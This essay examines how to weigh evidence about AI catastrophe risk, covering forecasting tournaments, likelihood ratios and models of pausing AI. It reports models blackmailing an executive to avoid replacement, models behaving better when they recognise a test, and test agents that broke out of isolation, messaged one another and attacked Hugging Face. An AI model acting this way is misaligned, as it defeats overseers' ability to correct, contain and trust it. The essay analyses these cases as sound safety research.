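The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, which came before the 2023 study, measured the gap in a larger group. According to the Forecasting Research Institute, 169 people, roughly half superforecasters and half experts, began making forecasts about AI, nuclear war, pandemics and climate change in June 2022. The tournament had four stages and rewarded both accurate forecasts and written arguments that made other people's forecasts more accurate. Participants stopped updating their forecasts on 31 October, a month before ChatGPT came out.

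The tournament defined a catastrophe as the death of at least 10% of humanity within five years. The table compares superforecasters with AI experts in the first two rows and with experts from every field in the last two.

| Event by 2100 | Experts | Superforecasters | Gap in bans |
|---|---|---|---|
| Catastrophe caused by AI | 12% | 2.13% | 0.80 |
| Extinction caused by AI | 3% | 0.38% | 0.91 |
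| Catastrophe from any cause | 20% | 9% | 0.40 |
| Extinction from any cause | 6% | 1% | 0.80 |

Experts and superforecasters disagree about the risk of extinction from all causes nearly as much as they do about the risk from AI alone. In *Ezra Karger on what superforecasters and experts think about existential risks*, the institute's research director says that people's beliefs about different risks were correlated. He suggests that people may differ in how fragile they think the world is, a difference in priors that would have little to do with AI. The evidence for this is limited because AI makes up a large part of the experts' total, so the two disagreements partly overlap. Karger also cautions that nobody knows how to get good forecasts of very unlikely events.

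The organisers hoped to combine experts' knowledge and superforecasters' skill into a shared estimate, as Astral Codex Ten's *The Extinction Tournament* describes, but the two groups hardly changed their estimates. A participant who commented on Carlsmith's post about the superforecasters gave some support to Scott Alexander's complaint about the format, saying that there was barely any arguing, at least in their subgroup.

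### Who was more accurate?

By mid-2025, 38 of the tournament's short-term questions had answers. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* found that experts and superforecasters did about equally well overall, and that both easily beat a group of educated members of the public. Both experts and superforecasters overestimated progress in climate technology and underestimated progress in AI.

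On AI, the superforecasters were further off. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* reports that language models scored much higher than forecast on MATH, MMLU and QuALITY, which test mathematics, general knowledge and reading. Longterm Wiki, a website with machine-written summaries, reports that superforecasters gave the AI outcomes that happened an average probability of 9.7%, while experts gave them 24.6%. Those figures need checking against the original study.

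This is a real test of the slow-change reference class, which did badly on AI. But it doesn't show that the experts were right about extinction. The superforecasters who reviewed Carlsmith's premises already expected powerful AI to arrive and to be hard to align. Their overall estimate was low because of the later premises, about whether people can contain the damage, and a model's score on a mathematics test is weak evidence about those. Someone like Wallace, whose estimate is low because he expects slow progress, has much more reason to raise it.

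In November 2025, the Forecasting Research Institute launched a panel of 339 experts in computer science, the AI industry, economics and policy, who answer questions about AI roughly every month. Their repeated answers can show whether experts' forecasts change as AI improves. But even if experts and superforecasters came to agree on when powerful AI will arrive, the gap between their extinction forecasts could remain, because people who expect it in the same year can disagree completely about what it will do.

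### How much of a prior is old evidence?

These forecasters' priors, like Ana's and Ben's, already include earlier evidence. Carlsmith's estimate rose from about 5% in April 2021 to more than 10% in May 2022, which implies a combined likelihood ratio above 2 for whatever he learned or reconsidered that year. In a study that began in June 2022, his prior would have been the higher figure.

Much of that earlier material was theory. *A Review of the Evidence for Existential Risk from AI* (2023) looked at experiments, conceptual arguments and expert opinion about AI systems that pursue the wrong goals and seek power, and judged the evidence "concerning but inconclusive". The central theoretical claim is instrumental convergence, the idea that systems with very different goals will seek many of the same things, such as resources and protection from being switched off. Several skeptics in the 2023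 study accepted that this was possible but saw no evidence that it was likely.

David Thorstad, who gave the lowest estimate of Carlsmith's reviewers, has since set out the same objection at length. In *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (2026), he argues that none of the leading defences of instrumental convergence establishes it in a form strong enough to support the argument that AI will disempower humanity. His review of Carlsmith had already asked for a more positive argument for the claim. So the 2.88-ban gap between him and Lifland on alignment difficulty may come mainly from judging the same argument differently, which would make it a dispute about evidence rather than a difference in gut feeling.

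An argument can have a likelihood ratio like any other evidence. Suppose two people both start at 0.1% and then read the case for AI risk. To end up at 20%, the first must think a case this convincing is about 250 times as likely to exist if the danger is real as if it isn't. The second might think people can build an equally convincing case for half of all imaginary dangers. Even if every real danger had such a case, the ratio would be 2, and the probability would rise only to 0.2%.

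The two of them disagree about how often persuasive, many-step arguments turn out to be wrong. Stella, who was in the concerned camp, said one of the skeptics' best points was that such arguments are often wrong. In principle, one could check by collecting past predictions of this kind and counting how many came true. As a related test for future work, Rosenberg and colleagues suggest checking whether people who trust theoretical arguments forecast better or worse than others.

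Other people's opinions are also old evidence, and it is hard to count them only once. Carlsmith admits that his friends and colleagues are heavily selected for worrying about AI, which probably affects his thinking in ways he can't fully correct. He also noticed that if higher estimates from the superforecasters would have made him more worried, their lower estimates should make him less worried. He moved somewhat toward their estimates, but not far, because their written arguments hadn't persuaded him and their accuracy on long-term questions is unproven.

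Rosenberg and colleagues suggest that some of the difference may come from professional training, personality and social incentives rather than evidence. They noticed that the skeptics spent more time on each question and were more likely to meet deadlines, and early readers guessed that the concerned camp might be more open to new experiences, but nobody measured these personality traits.

How much of the gap between the camps comes from old evidence depends on the probability the concerned forecasters held before they heard the arguments. If they started at 0.1%, like the skeptics, the arguments had to supply all 2.4 bans needed to reach 20%. If the fate of the mammoths had put them at 5%, the arguments had to supply only a likelihood ratio of less than 5, or about 0.7 bans. The 2023 study collected its first forecasts in April of that year, long after most of the concerned camp had made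 up their minds about the theory.

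## How the two camps read the same finding

People's starting probabilities already reflect the evidence they have seen, so disagreements about how to read evidence are easiest to see in a finding that hasn't come in yet. In the 2023 study, participants estimated how probable a catastrophe would be if various things happened by 2030. Each answer implies a likelihood ratio, which is the person's odds of catastrophe given the finding divided by their odds before it.

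If METR found that AI could copy itself, acquire resources and avoid being shut down, Yael would move from 22.9% to 30.5%. Her odds would rise from 0.297 to 0.439, a likelihood ratio of 1.5. Blake would move from 0.20% to 0.22%, a ratio of 1.1. Neither treats the finding as strong evidence.

After the finding, the median skeptic's probability rises from 0.1% to 1%, a factor of 10, while the median concerned participant's stays at 25%. This would narrow the gap between the medians from 2.5 bans to 1.5.

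### Whose median?

Rosenberg and colleagues also report a second set of medians, with the earlier ratios of 2.5 for the skeptics and 1.5 for the concerned camp. In that set, the gap shrinks by about 0.2 bans instead of a whole ban, which weakens the case that the skeptics are open to evidence and the concerned camp is not.

The two sets differ because the median forecaster can be one person before the finding and another after it. One concerned forecaster started at 25%, the camp's median, and would have dropped to 17% after the finding. The camp's median would still be 25%, because other people's forecasts moved too. The second set seems to follow individuals instead, since its figures for the concerned camp, 22.9% and 30.5%, are exactly Yael's.

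Individual answers are safer, and they also show the two probabilities behind each ratio. Gus, a skeptic, gave the finding a 3.5% chance, and a catastrophe a 5% chance if the finding came. Multiplying these gives 0.175%, which is 35% of his total risk of 0.5%. So Gus must think that if a catastrophe is coming, there is a 35% chance that evaluators find these abilities first. The same method gives a 3.3% chance of the finding if no catastrophe is coming.

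| Participant | Before | After the finding | Chance of the finding if a catastrophe is coming | Chance if not | Likelihood ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kim (skeptic) | 0.02% | 5% | 25% | 0.1% | 263 |
| Gus (skeptic) | 0.5% | 5% | 35% | 3.3% | 10 |
| Flint (skeptic) | 1.1% | 1.3% | 1.2% | 1.0% | 1.2 |
| Blake (skeptic) | 0.20% | 0.22% | 16.5% | 15% | 1.1 |
| Yael (concerned) | 22.9% | 30.5% | 42% | 28% | 1.5 |
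| Riley (concerned) | 30% | 35% | 64% | 51% | 1.3 |
| Ume (concerned) | 60% | 3% | 0.3% | 15% | 0.02 |

Kim and Blake are both skeptics, but they disagree more about this finding than Blake and Yael do. Kim feared a self-copying AI that works in secret like a computer virus, and thought a single mistake or "a single grumpy human" could set one off. Gus thought the finding would mean people were designing networks that are hard to control and on their way to acting independently, even if the networks weren't yet misaligned.

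Unlike everyone else in the table, Ume takes a finding that a system can copy itself and resist shutdown as a sign of less danger. Ume argued that to produce this finding, a misaligned system would have to be clever enough to do these things but foolish enough to show them to its testers before it could win. A public demonstration is therefore more likely to come from an aligned system that is cooperating. If 2030 passes without such a finding, Ume's estimate rises slightly, to about 64%.

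Zoe, also in the concerned camp, would be a bit less worried because the finding would show that evaluators were doing their job well. Riley thought it would make an adequate policy response more likely but also mean that powerful AI was closer, and didn't know which effect would be larger. Xander counted only the second effect and went from 35% to 45%, which multiplies the odds by about 1.5.

After a positive finding, Gus the skeptic would be at 5%, higher than Ume at 3%, even though Ume's starting probability was 120 times Gus's.

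The skeptics would also learn more from the question than they expect if the concerned camp is right about how likely a yes is. When Rosenberg and colleagues recalculated using the concerned camp's probability of a yes, the question rose from eighth to second on the skeptics' list, and its value to the median skeptic grew about 120-fold.

### What people picture when they hear "yes"

Several skeptics gave low ratios because they doubted that a yes would mean much. The evaluators had to demonstrate the three abilities in real conditions or a close simulation, but they could decide what counted as effective. "Evading deactivation" could cover anything from restarting a copy after someone switches one off to running undetected on other people's servers.

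James pointed out that the abilities might be barely present, that the AI wouldn't have to use them outside a test or harm anybody, and that a yes would probably make people strengthen their safeguards. Ash could imagine an AI meeting the conditions "in an underwhelming way". Eve thought safety organisations had powerful incentives to conclude that an AI had technically met them. Blake thought the question was mostly about whether evaluators could pressure a model into such behavior under artificial conditions. He said he would give a far lower probability to a model doing this unprompted in the wild.

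This explains how Blake could give the finding a 15% chance, much higher than most skeptics did, and hardly care about it. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a genuine demonstration has a 30% chance if AI is on course for catastrophe and a 0.5% chance if it isn't, a ratio of 60. Suppose also that evaluators would announce a merely technical yes another 20% of the time in either case. The chance of either kind of yes is then 50% in the dangerous case and 20.5% in the safe one, and the ratio falls to 2.4.

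Alex Lawsen, who commented on the study, suggested that the camps may often be imagining different events. When asked whether an AI will resist being shut down, a worried person may think of one that defies a powerful government, while a skeptic thinks of an event that barely satisfies the question's wording. Their ratios then differ, but the two might update identically if the same event happened. Rosenberg and colleagues agree and say better wording would reduce the problem but not remove it.

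Conditional questions are also ambiguous in another way. When asked about a new AI law, a forecaster could estimate the law's effect on the risk, or what its passing would reveal about the world. A good law might lower the risk, but governments might pass it only after something alarming had happened. Rosenberg and colleagues think most participants answered in the second way, so a forecaster whose estimate rises if the law passes doesn't necessarily oppose it.

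### Findings that move only one camp

The table gives both camps' medians for several other findings, starting from 25% and 0.1%. The ratios have the same weakness as before, because the person at a camp's median can change from one estimate to the next.

| If this happened by 2030 | Concerned | Ratio | Skeptics | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| An agreed solution, in theory, to the alignment problem | 2% | 1/16 | 0.10% | 1 |
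| Three of five leading alignment researchers halve their estimates | 6% | 1/5 | 0.10% | 1 |
| A language model that reliably never describes violence | 8% | 1/4 | 0.10% | 1 |
| An enforced international pause of at least six months | 9% | 1/3 | 0.09% | 0.9 |
| War between major powers | 40% | 2 | 0.20% | 2 |
| An AI sways a democratic election on its own | 20% | 0.75 | 1% | 10 |
| Two escalating disasters caused by AI | 17% | 0.6 | 1.3% | 13 |

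The concerned camp's largest move is in the top row, where the median skeptic doesn't move at all. The median forecast in both camps was a 5% chance of an alignment solution by 2030. For someone holding the concerned camp's median forecasts, a solution has a 6.5% chance if no catastrophe is coming and a 0.4% chance if one is. For the median skeptic, the two chances are the same, so a solution would not be evidence about whether a catastrophe is coming.

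The wording gives skeptics one reason to discount the solution. It only required most people who had thought carefully about it to agree that the solution should work, and the concerned camp would choose the experts who judged it. People who distrust theory also give less weight to a theoretical solution. Many skeptics already expected people to keep AI under control through practical fixes, so a theorem may have seemed irrelevant. Rounding could also contribute, because a person who writes "0.1%" may not bother to change it to 0.08%.

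The researchers in the second row were Paul Christiano, Nate Soares, Neel Nanda, Richard Ngo and Rohin Shah. Of the nine skeptics who answered this question, seven would not have changed their estimates, and two would have been less worried. Gus said these researchers seemed to think very differently from him, so if they couldn't convince him now, he wasn't sure he should follow them when they changed their minds, though it would depend on their reasons.

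The concerned camp cared about the model that never describes violence mainly because of what it would show about researchers' understanding of language models. The question required solid theoretical grounds for believing that the model would never describe violence, and the model also had to resist people trying to trick it. Several participants said that meeting these requirements would mean researchers had learned to understand what goes on inside language models. Ume thought this would take very advanced tools.

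Some findings would alarm only the skeptics. If an AI swayed an election on its own, their odds would rise tenfold, because many of them doubted that AI would seek power at all. The concerned camp's median would fall slightly, to 20%, because many in that camp already expected such behavior and a visible early failure might frighten governments into acting.

The median response to the finding on war is the same in both camps, a doubling of the odds. The camps therefore remain 2.5 bans apart (a factor of about 300 in odds), although the gap in percentage points grows from 25 to 40.

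The concerned camp agreed more than the skeptics did on whether an event would make them more or less worried. All of them would become less worried if the researchers changed their minds or the US adopted a list of proposed AI policies, and all would become more worried if an AI wrote and deployed better AI software without asking. The skeptics were more likely to answer that an event would make no difference.

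### Would explosive growth be good news?

The question of whether the world economy will grow by more than 15% in a year by 2070 divided each camp. The concerned camp's median would barely move, from 25% to 26%, but six of its eleven members would become less worried and five would become more worried. Of the skeptics, two would become less worried, five would become more worried, and four wouldn't change.

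Vincent and Stella are both in the concerned camp, but their readings are far apart. Their answers imply starting probabilities of about 30% for Vincent and about 10% for Stella.

| | Vincent | Stella |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of such growth by 2070 | 35% | 52% |
| Catastrophe if it happens | 60% | 1% |
| Catastrophe if it doesn't | 13.9% | 19.8% |
| Likelihood ratio of growth | 3.5 | 1/11 |

Vincent thought that economically useful AI and AI capable of ending the world would have a lot in common, so growth would be a sign that the dangerous kind had arrived. He also thought that companies take a long time to roll out new systems, so growth could stay gradual even as AI became very dangerous.

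Stella had read the question's terms, which counted output from other planets but not output from AI that humans don't control. So a yes would mean that people had built AI powerful enough to transform the economy and were still in charge of it. For a catastrophe to happen later, a newer system would have to escape the methods that had worked on the earlier ones, and the earlier ones would have to be unable to help.

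Vincent and Stella disagree partly about AI itself. Vincent evidently thought that control over one generation of AI is weak evidence about the next, while Stella thought it is strong evidence. But some of the difference comes from one clause in the question's definition. If the question had counted all growth, including growth produced by AI that had escaped human control, Stella would have lost her main reason for reassurance. It is worth checking that both understood the question the same way before comparing how well they read the evidence.

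Xander would drop from 35% to about 25% for the slightly different reason that humanity would have survived the year in question. Among the skeptics, Ash would go from 0.1% to 0.5% and Dean from 1% to 0.7%. Flint saw no link, because he thought extinction would come from misalignment, and he didn't consider growth evidence about that.

### Blackmail in a made-up company

Arguments about real tests depend on the same two probabilities. In June 2025, researchers working with Anthropic published experiments in which AI models managed the email of a fictional company. In the best-known one, the model read emails showing that an executive planned to replace it that afternoon and was having an affair. Lynch, Wright and colleagues (2025) reported in *Agentic Misalignment* that Claude Opus 4 and Gemini 2.5 Flash threatened to expose the affair in 96% of runs, and GPT-4.1 and Grok 3 Beta in 80%.

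Lynch and colleagues advised caution about giving current models sensitive information with little supervision. They also said that they knew of no such case in real use and had deliberately left the models few options. They added that putting the affair and the replacement so close together might have made blackmail seem like the obvious next step in the story.

A month later, Summerfield, Luettgau and colleagues (2025), most of them at the UK's AI Security Institute, published *Lessons from a Chimp*, a critique of research on AI "scheming", which means secretly pursuing goals that people didn't intend. The paper compares this research with attempts in the 1970s to teach apes sign language. Those researchers had grown fond of their animals, saw conversation in their signs, and relied too much on striking anecdotes. When Herbert Terrace reviewed videotapes of his own chimpanzee, Nim, he found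 that many of Nim's signs copied what his teachers had just signed. Summerfield and colleagues thought work on scheming risked the same mistakes, and asked for clearer theories, proper control conditions and less talk of what models "want".

Suppose a model that would blackmail someone in real use does so in this test 96% of the time. It is harder to estimate how often a harmless model, one that would never blackmail anyone in real use, does so in the test. If a harmless model does so 80% of the time because it is completing an obvious story, the likelihood ratio is 1.2. A person who starts with a 2% probability that the model would blackmail someone in real use then moves to 2.4%. If a harmless model does so only 4% of the time, the ratio is 24 and the same person moves to 33%.

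A good control condition helps estimate how often a harmless model would behave the same way. Lynch and colleagues ran versions in which nobody planned to replace the model and its goals didn't conflict with the company's, and the models almost never resorted to blackmail. This rules out the idea that an office scenario alone prompts blackmail. But it doesn't show how often a harmless model would resort to blackmail under the same pressure, which is the number in dispute.

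The strength of the evidence also depends on the hypothesis. The experiment is very strong evidence that Claude Opus 4's training hadn't ruled out blackmail under pressure, because a model whose training had ruled it out would hardly ever do it. It is weak evidence that the model will blackmail its users next year. People who call the experiment alarming and people who call it contrived can both be right if they are judging different claims.

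### Passing a test by recognizing it

Reassuring results can be weak evidence because a dangerous model may produce them too. Suppose a dangerous model fails a test 90% of the time and a safe model always passes. One pass then has a likelihood ratio of 0.1, and it cuts a 2% probability of danger to 0.2%. But suppose the dangerous model has an 80% chance of recognizing the test, always behaves well when it does, and otherwise still fails 90% of the time. It then passes 82% of the time, and a pass only cuts the 2% to about 1.6%.

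Running the same test ten times would add little evidence. If the model recognizes that kind of test, it recognizes it in all ten runs, so the ratio only falls from 0.82 to 0.80. A new test that the model doesn't recognize would provide far more evidence than any number of repeats.

Models can often recognize tests. In *Large Language Models Often Know When They Are Being Evaluated*, Needham, Edkins and colleagues (2025) asked models to distinguish transcripts of tests from transcripts of real use. On a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect, the best model scored 0.83 and a group of people scored 0.92.

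In their blackmail experiment, Lynch and colleagues had Claude Opus 4 consider whether it was in a test. It blackmailed the executive in 55% of the runs where it wrote that the situation was real, and in 6.5% of the runs where it wrote that it was being tested.

People worried about AI can take this finding to mean that ordinary safety tests understate bad behavior, perhaps eightfold. Skeptics can reply that a model's written opinion isn't a reliable guide to what drives its behavior. They can add that the researchers didn't assign the belief at random, so whatever led a model to write "this is real" may also have led it to write a threat. This reply weakens the eightfold figure, but it doesn't restore confidence in tests that find no bad behavior, because a skeptic who thinks models treat tests as fiction has to admit that good behavior may be part of the fiction too.

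### The attack on Hugging Face

An incident in July 2026 was harder to call contrived, because the victim was real. OpenAI was testing the hacking skills of a large number of AI agents, systems that carry out tasks on their own. Between 11 and 13 July, some of them broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. Hugging Face disclosed the attack on 16 July, and OpenAI concluded four days later that its own agents had probably carried it out, according to its *OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (2026).

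METR investigated and reported in August that about 1,200 agents, which were supposed to be isolated from one another, had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an unauthorized board. About 700 of them joined the attack. The agents seemed mainly to be trying to find out how the test was scored, not to steal the answers.

The participants in the 2023 study were discussing a hypothetical finding, not this attack, but their comments already contain much of what people can say about it. James's objection that a model might have dangerous abilities without ever using them outside a test doesn't apply here. His prediction that people would respond with stronger safeguards held up better, since OpenAI afterwards paused some training of its latest models for two weeks. Blake had said he would give a far lower probability to a model doing such things unprompted in the wild. OpenAI had asked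 the agents to hack, but not to hack Hugging Face, so he could reasonably dispute whether the attack counts as unprompted.

On the concerned side, Xander had quoted the line that an AI needn't hate people to destroy them, because it can use their atoms for something else. METR's account of the motive fits that worry, since the agents apparently attacked a company that had nothing to do with the scoring system at issue. Zoe's and Ume's reasons for reassurance don't apply here. Zoe would have been encouraged by evaluators who caught dangerous behavior, but this evaluation failed to contain it. Ume expected an aligned system to show its abilities politely.

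Even if Blake gave the attack a tiny chance beforehand, it should raise his estimate of danger only if it was more likely in a dangerous future than in a safe one. Suppose two people both think an incident like this had a 60% chance of happening by now if AI is on course for catastrophe. One thinks that any skilled agents told to hack, behind a leaky barrier, would do it sooner or later, and gives it a 40% chance even if AI turns out fine. For her, the incident is 1.5 times as likely if AI is on course for catastrophe as if it isn't. The other thinks it would rarely happen with systems that people can control, and gives it a 5% chance if AI turns out fine, which makes it 12 times as likely on the path to catastrophe.

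| | Before | With a ratio of 1.5 | With a ratio of 12 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Blake's starting point | 0.20% | 0.30% | 2.3% |
| Yael's starting point | 22.9% | 31% | 78% |

These likelihood ratios are invented, but the priors are real. Even if Blake and Yael both settled on a ratio of 12, their log odds would be as far apart as they were before the finding. If Blake settled on 12 and Yael stayed at 1.5, Blake would still be at about 2% and Yael at 31%.

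### Has the METR question been answered?

The question runs until the end of 2030, and its conditions don't appear to have been met by early October 2026. It resolves yes only if METR or a similar group concludes that leading models have all three abilities. The attack bears on the second, acquiring resources, and perhaps on the third, since the agents went unidentified for about a week. But breaking into a company and sending messages doesn't show that agents can make working copies of themselves and keep them running after somebody tries to stop them. METR's account of the attack is about coordination and motive, and an evaluator would still have to establish the remaining abilities.

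The incident comes closer to another of the study's questions. It asked whether developers would try to disable or destroy an AI system that had cost at least $10 million after it sought power, for example by hacking on its own initiative. The median skeptic gave this a 5% chance by 2030 and the median concerned participant 30%. The judges would have to decide whether containing the agents counts as disabling the system, and whether the agents were acting on their own initiative during a hacking test. If the incident did count, the medians imply ratios of about 2 for the skeptics and 1.3 for the concerned.

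Nobody seems to have published new forecasts from the 22 participants, so readers can't check whether either camp has changed its forecasts as it said it would. Outsiders can't follow up with the participants because they took part under aliases. The Forecasting Research Institute's grading of its 2022 tournament doesn't help, because it covered people's forecasts of events, not their forecasts of how they would react to them.

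Even a new survey would be hard to interpret, because the participants said what they would think if one particular thing happened, and many things have happened since. If Gus were now at 5%, the cause could be the attack, three years of progress, or growing worry among other superforecasters. Rosenberg and colleagues note that there is little evidence on whether people make this kind of conditional forecast accurately. The cleanest test would be to ask the same people again shortly before the results of a major evaluation come out, and once more the week after.

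## How harms and forgone benefits are weighed

Suppose Blake and Yael came to agree completely about the Hugging Face attack and about how probable a catastrophe is. They could still disagree about whether to pause AI development, because that also depends on the cost ratio. Ruth's cost ratio was a single number, 1/20, but several quantities go into such a number:

cost ratio = loss from acting needlessly ÷ (harm from the danger × share of that harm the action would prevent)

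The downsides of pausing AI development include delayed medicines, slower income growth and ground lost to rivals that don't pause.

Rivals affect the weighing in two ways. If AI is safe, holding back means losing money and influence to them. If AI is dangerous, holding back does less good, because a rival that keeps going may cause the catastrophe anyway. Counting both effects isn't double counting, because they apply in different cases.

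### Two people with the same values

Nora and Omar are considering a one-year worldwide pause. They care equally about everyone now alive and count every death the same. In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (2026), the philosopher Nick Bostrom puts deaths from disease, ageing and other causes at 170,000 a day, or about 62 million a year. Nora and Omar expect advanced AI to prevent a tenth of those deaths, so they think a needless one-year pause would lead to 6.2 million deaths that AI would have prevented. They also agree that a catastrophe would kill all 8 billion people, and that a year of safety research would cut the risk by a tenth if every developer really stopped.

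They disagree only about whether every developer would stop. Nora is sure they would, while Omar thinks there is one chance in ten.

| | Nora | Omar |
|---|---|---|
| Lives lost to a needless pause | 6.2 million | 6.2 million |
| Lives lost in a catastrophe | 8 billion | 8 billion |
| Share a pause would prevent | 10% | 1% |
| Cost ratio | 0.0078 | 0.078 |
| Lowest probability that justifies a pause | 0.8% | 7.2% |

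Their cost ratios differ by a factor of ten. If both put the danger at 3%, Nora expects a pause to save 24 million lives and lose 6 million, while Omar expects it to save 2.4 million and lose 6 million. They value lives identically but disagree about whether governments and companies would keep an agreement. In an argument, though, she might accuse him of gambling with everybody's life, and he might accuse her of forgetting the sick. Evidence could narrow their disagreement, for example by showing whether inspectors can tell that a large data centre is idle.

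### How a pause could fail

Bostrom lists many ways a pause could go wrong, and they affect different parts of the ratio. Some reduce the share of harm that a pause prevents. The pause could come too early to help, or move the work to less careful developers or secret programmes. A ban with an exemption for national security could push AI into the military. Computers and algorithms could keep improving during a pause, so that AI advances in a sudden and more dangerous jump when it ends.

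A needless pause could do further harm by becoming a permanent ban, causing a recession, or leaving behind an enforcement system powerful enough to threaten people's freedom.

These two groups of considerations conflict when people design a pause. A leading company can pause alone with few side effects, but only until a competitor catches up, and Bostrom says current leads are a few months at most. A tightly enforced world ban would leave fewer places for the work to continue, which increases the bottom of the ratio, but it would also be harder to lift, which increases the top.

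If a pause made catastrophe more likely, the bottom of the ratio would be negative, and no probability of danger would justify the pause. Some people who oppose a pause may therefore be very worried about AI. Asking them how likely catastrophe would be after a pause might show why they oppose it, while asking only how likely catastrophe is would not.

### Jones: income against survival

In *The A.I. Dilemma* (2023), the Stanford economist Charles Jones asked how much risk of extinction would be worth taking for faster economic growth. He supposed that AI could raise growth to 10% a year but that each year of using it carried a 1% chance of killing everyone. He made up the 1%, and he chose a very high growth rate to give AI the benefit of the doubt.

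To compare growth with lives, he needed a price for a year of life. Americans' choices about money and small risks imply a value of about $10 million for a 40-year-old with 40 years left, or $250,000 a year. Average consumption is about $40,000 a year, so a year of life is worth about six years' consumption. At a yearly risk of 1%, another year of AI costs 6% of a year's consumption and brings growth worth 10%, so it is worth using. If the yearly risk were 2%, the cost would be 12% and the best choice would be to stop at once.

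In general, Jones keeps using AI as long as

yearly risk × value of a year of life ≤ growth rate

where the value of a year of life is measured in years of consumption. That value rises as people get richer, because an extra dollar matters less to them while life becomes more enjoyable. With a 1% risk, they should stop once a year of life is worth ten years' consumption.

How soon that happens depends on how quickly extra income loses its value, which economists describe with γ (gamma). If γ is 1, each doubling of income adds the same amount of well-being. A year of life is then worth 6 + ln c, where c is consumption as a multiple of today's, so consumption must rise 55-fold for that value to reach 10. People should then use AI for 40 years, with a one-in-three chance of extinction. If γ is 2, a year of life is worth 7c − 1, and consumption must rise only 57% for that value to reach 10. People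 should then use AI for four and a half years, with a 4% chance of extinction.

Jones's second model replaces the yearly risk with a single risk when people adopt AI. Without AI, incomes grow by 2% a year and 1% of people die each year. The table gives the highest risk worth taking.

| γ | 10% growth | 10% growth, death rate halved | Infinite income | Infinite income, death rate halved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
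| 1.01 | 35% | 57% | 93% | 95% |
| 2 | 4.9% | 29% | 7.1% | 30% |
| 3 | 1.9% | 27% | 2.6% | 27% |

With a γ of 2 or 3, even infinite income justifies little more risk than 10% growth, because income can raise well-being only up to a limit. Longer lives aren't subject to that limit. Halving the death rate doubles life expectancy from 100 to 200 years, and at a γ of 2 it raises the acceptable risk from 4.9% to 29%.

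Each break-even risk can be converted into a cost ratio, which is everything people lose by giving up a safe AI for good, divided by the value of the future they would have had without AI. A break-even risk of 4.9% gives a ratio of 0.052, and one of 29% gives 0.41. Two economists who agree on everything else, including γ, can therefore have cost ratios that differ by a factor of about eight if only one of them expects AI to halve death rates. Lowering γ from 2 to 1.01 in the first column multiplies the ratio by about ten.

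People's values also matter, including how much they care about the distant future. When Jones gives later years more weight, the acceptable risk for infinite income alone falls from 2.6% to 0.9% at a γ of 3. But if AI also halves death rates, the acceptable risk rises to 91%, because every later generation lives longer too. Part of that rise comes from assuming a fixed birth rate, which makes the population grow faster forever. In a simpler version with a constant number of births, doubling everyone's lifespan is worth a risk of up to 50%.

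### What waiting adds to Jones's model

The weakness of these large figures is that they assume people must either take the risk now or give up AI for good. Someone who cares about future generations might prefer to delay AI until it is safer and gain the longer lives then. Jones accepts that waiting may be best while safety work can still lower the risk, and says his calculations apply once it can't.

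*'The AI Dilemma'* (Houlden, 2024) extends Jones's model to include growth from other sources and safety progress during a pause. In August 2025, Houlden reported an error in the code behind the paper's table of optimal pauses. The code had settled on choices that were better than similar ones but not the best available. Corrected code showed that some pause was optimal in cases he identified. Anyone who uses such a model to settle an argument about pauses should check how it treats waiting.

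Spending money to reduce AI's existential risk is a middle course between going ahead with AI development and stopping it. Jones's October 2025 slides, *Artificial Intelligence and Economic Growth*, list a later paper of his on how much to spend.

### Bostrom: the interests of people now alive

Bostrom's paper is about superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people, and he considers only the effects on people who already exist. He assumes they have an average of 40 years left. He thinks that if superintelligence goes well, medicine could keep everyone's death rate at that of a healthy 20-year-old, which would give them a life expectancy of about 1,400 years.

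Suppose the choice is between launching now, with some chance x that everyone dies immediately, and never launching. Launching increases the average person's remaining life if

(1 − x) × 1,400 > 40

which is true for any x below 97%. In terms of the cost ratio, giving up a safe superintelligence costs each person 1,360 years, and launching a deadly one costs each person 40. The ratio is 34, so a false alarm is much worse than a missed danger. If medicine added only 20 years, the ratio would be 0.5 and the break-even risk 33%.

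The 97% figure rests on the assumption that a small chance of a very long life is worth as much as a large chance of an ordinary one, so it doesn't mean that most people would accept such a risk. Bostrom notes that few people would take a coin flip that either doubled their remaining years or killed them at once. He models this reluctance with a γ of 0.26, applied to years of life instead of income. In the simple calculation above, that would lower the break-even risk only to about 93%, because 1,400 years is so much longer than 40.

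Never launching is also an extreme alternative. Bostrom next lets people wait while safety research lowers the risk, although some of them will die in the meantime. The table gives some of the optimal waiting times from *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*.

| Yearly fall in the risk from safety work | Starting risk 5% | 20% | 50% | 80% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | Launch now | Launch now | Launch now | Launch now |
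| 1% | Launch now | Launch now | Launch now | 14 years |
| 10% | Launch now | 8 months | 9.4 years | 13.8 years |
| 50% | 7 months | 2.6 years | 3.9 years | 4.6 years |
| 90% | 8 months | 1.3 years | 1.7 years | 1.9 years |

The percentages in the first column are shares of whatever risk remains, so a 10% fall takes a 20% risk to 18%. In the 8-month entry, the starting risk is 20% and a year's research removes about 2 percentage points of risk. During that year, about 2.5% of people die of ordinary causes and lose an 80% chance of a very long life, which is also a loss of about 2 points. The gain and the loss are nearly equal, so it isn't worth waiting long. At a starting risk of 50%, a year's research removes about 5 points and the loss from deaths is only 1.25 points, so waiting is much more attractive.

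Waiting times change a good deal if people care less about the far future. If the risk is 50% and research can't reduce it, discounting the future by 3% a year changes the best choice from launching immediately to never launching.

Bostrom's advice also includes a pause. He expects safety research to progress fastest once researchers have the finished system to study, so he favours moving quickly until then and slowing down before wide use. In one of his scenarios, the system already exists and poses a 20% risk, which research reduces quickly for about 16 months before progress slows. The best pause in that scenario lasts 1.3 years. People who cite him for speed and people who want a late pause can both find support in his paper.

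Bostrom's assumptions about medicine explain much of his impatience. Suppose a one-year delay would cut the risk by a tenth, as Nora believes. On Bostrom's figures, a needless delay takes an average of about 34 years of life from each person, because 2.5% of people die before they can get the new medicine. If the launch would have killed everyone, the delay saves an average of about 137 years per person. The cost ratio is 0.25, about 32 times Nora's. Both ratios assume a delay would help by the same amount, but she expects AI to prevent one death in ten, and he expects it to give people more than a thousand extra years.

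### Objections to Bostrom's premises

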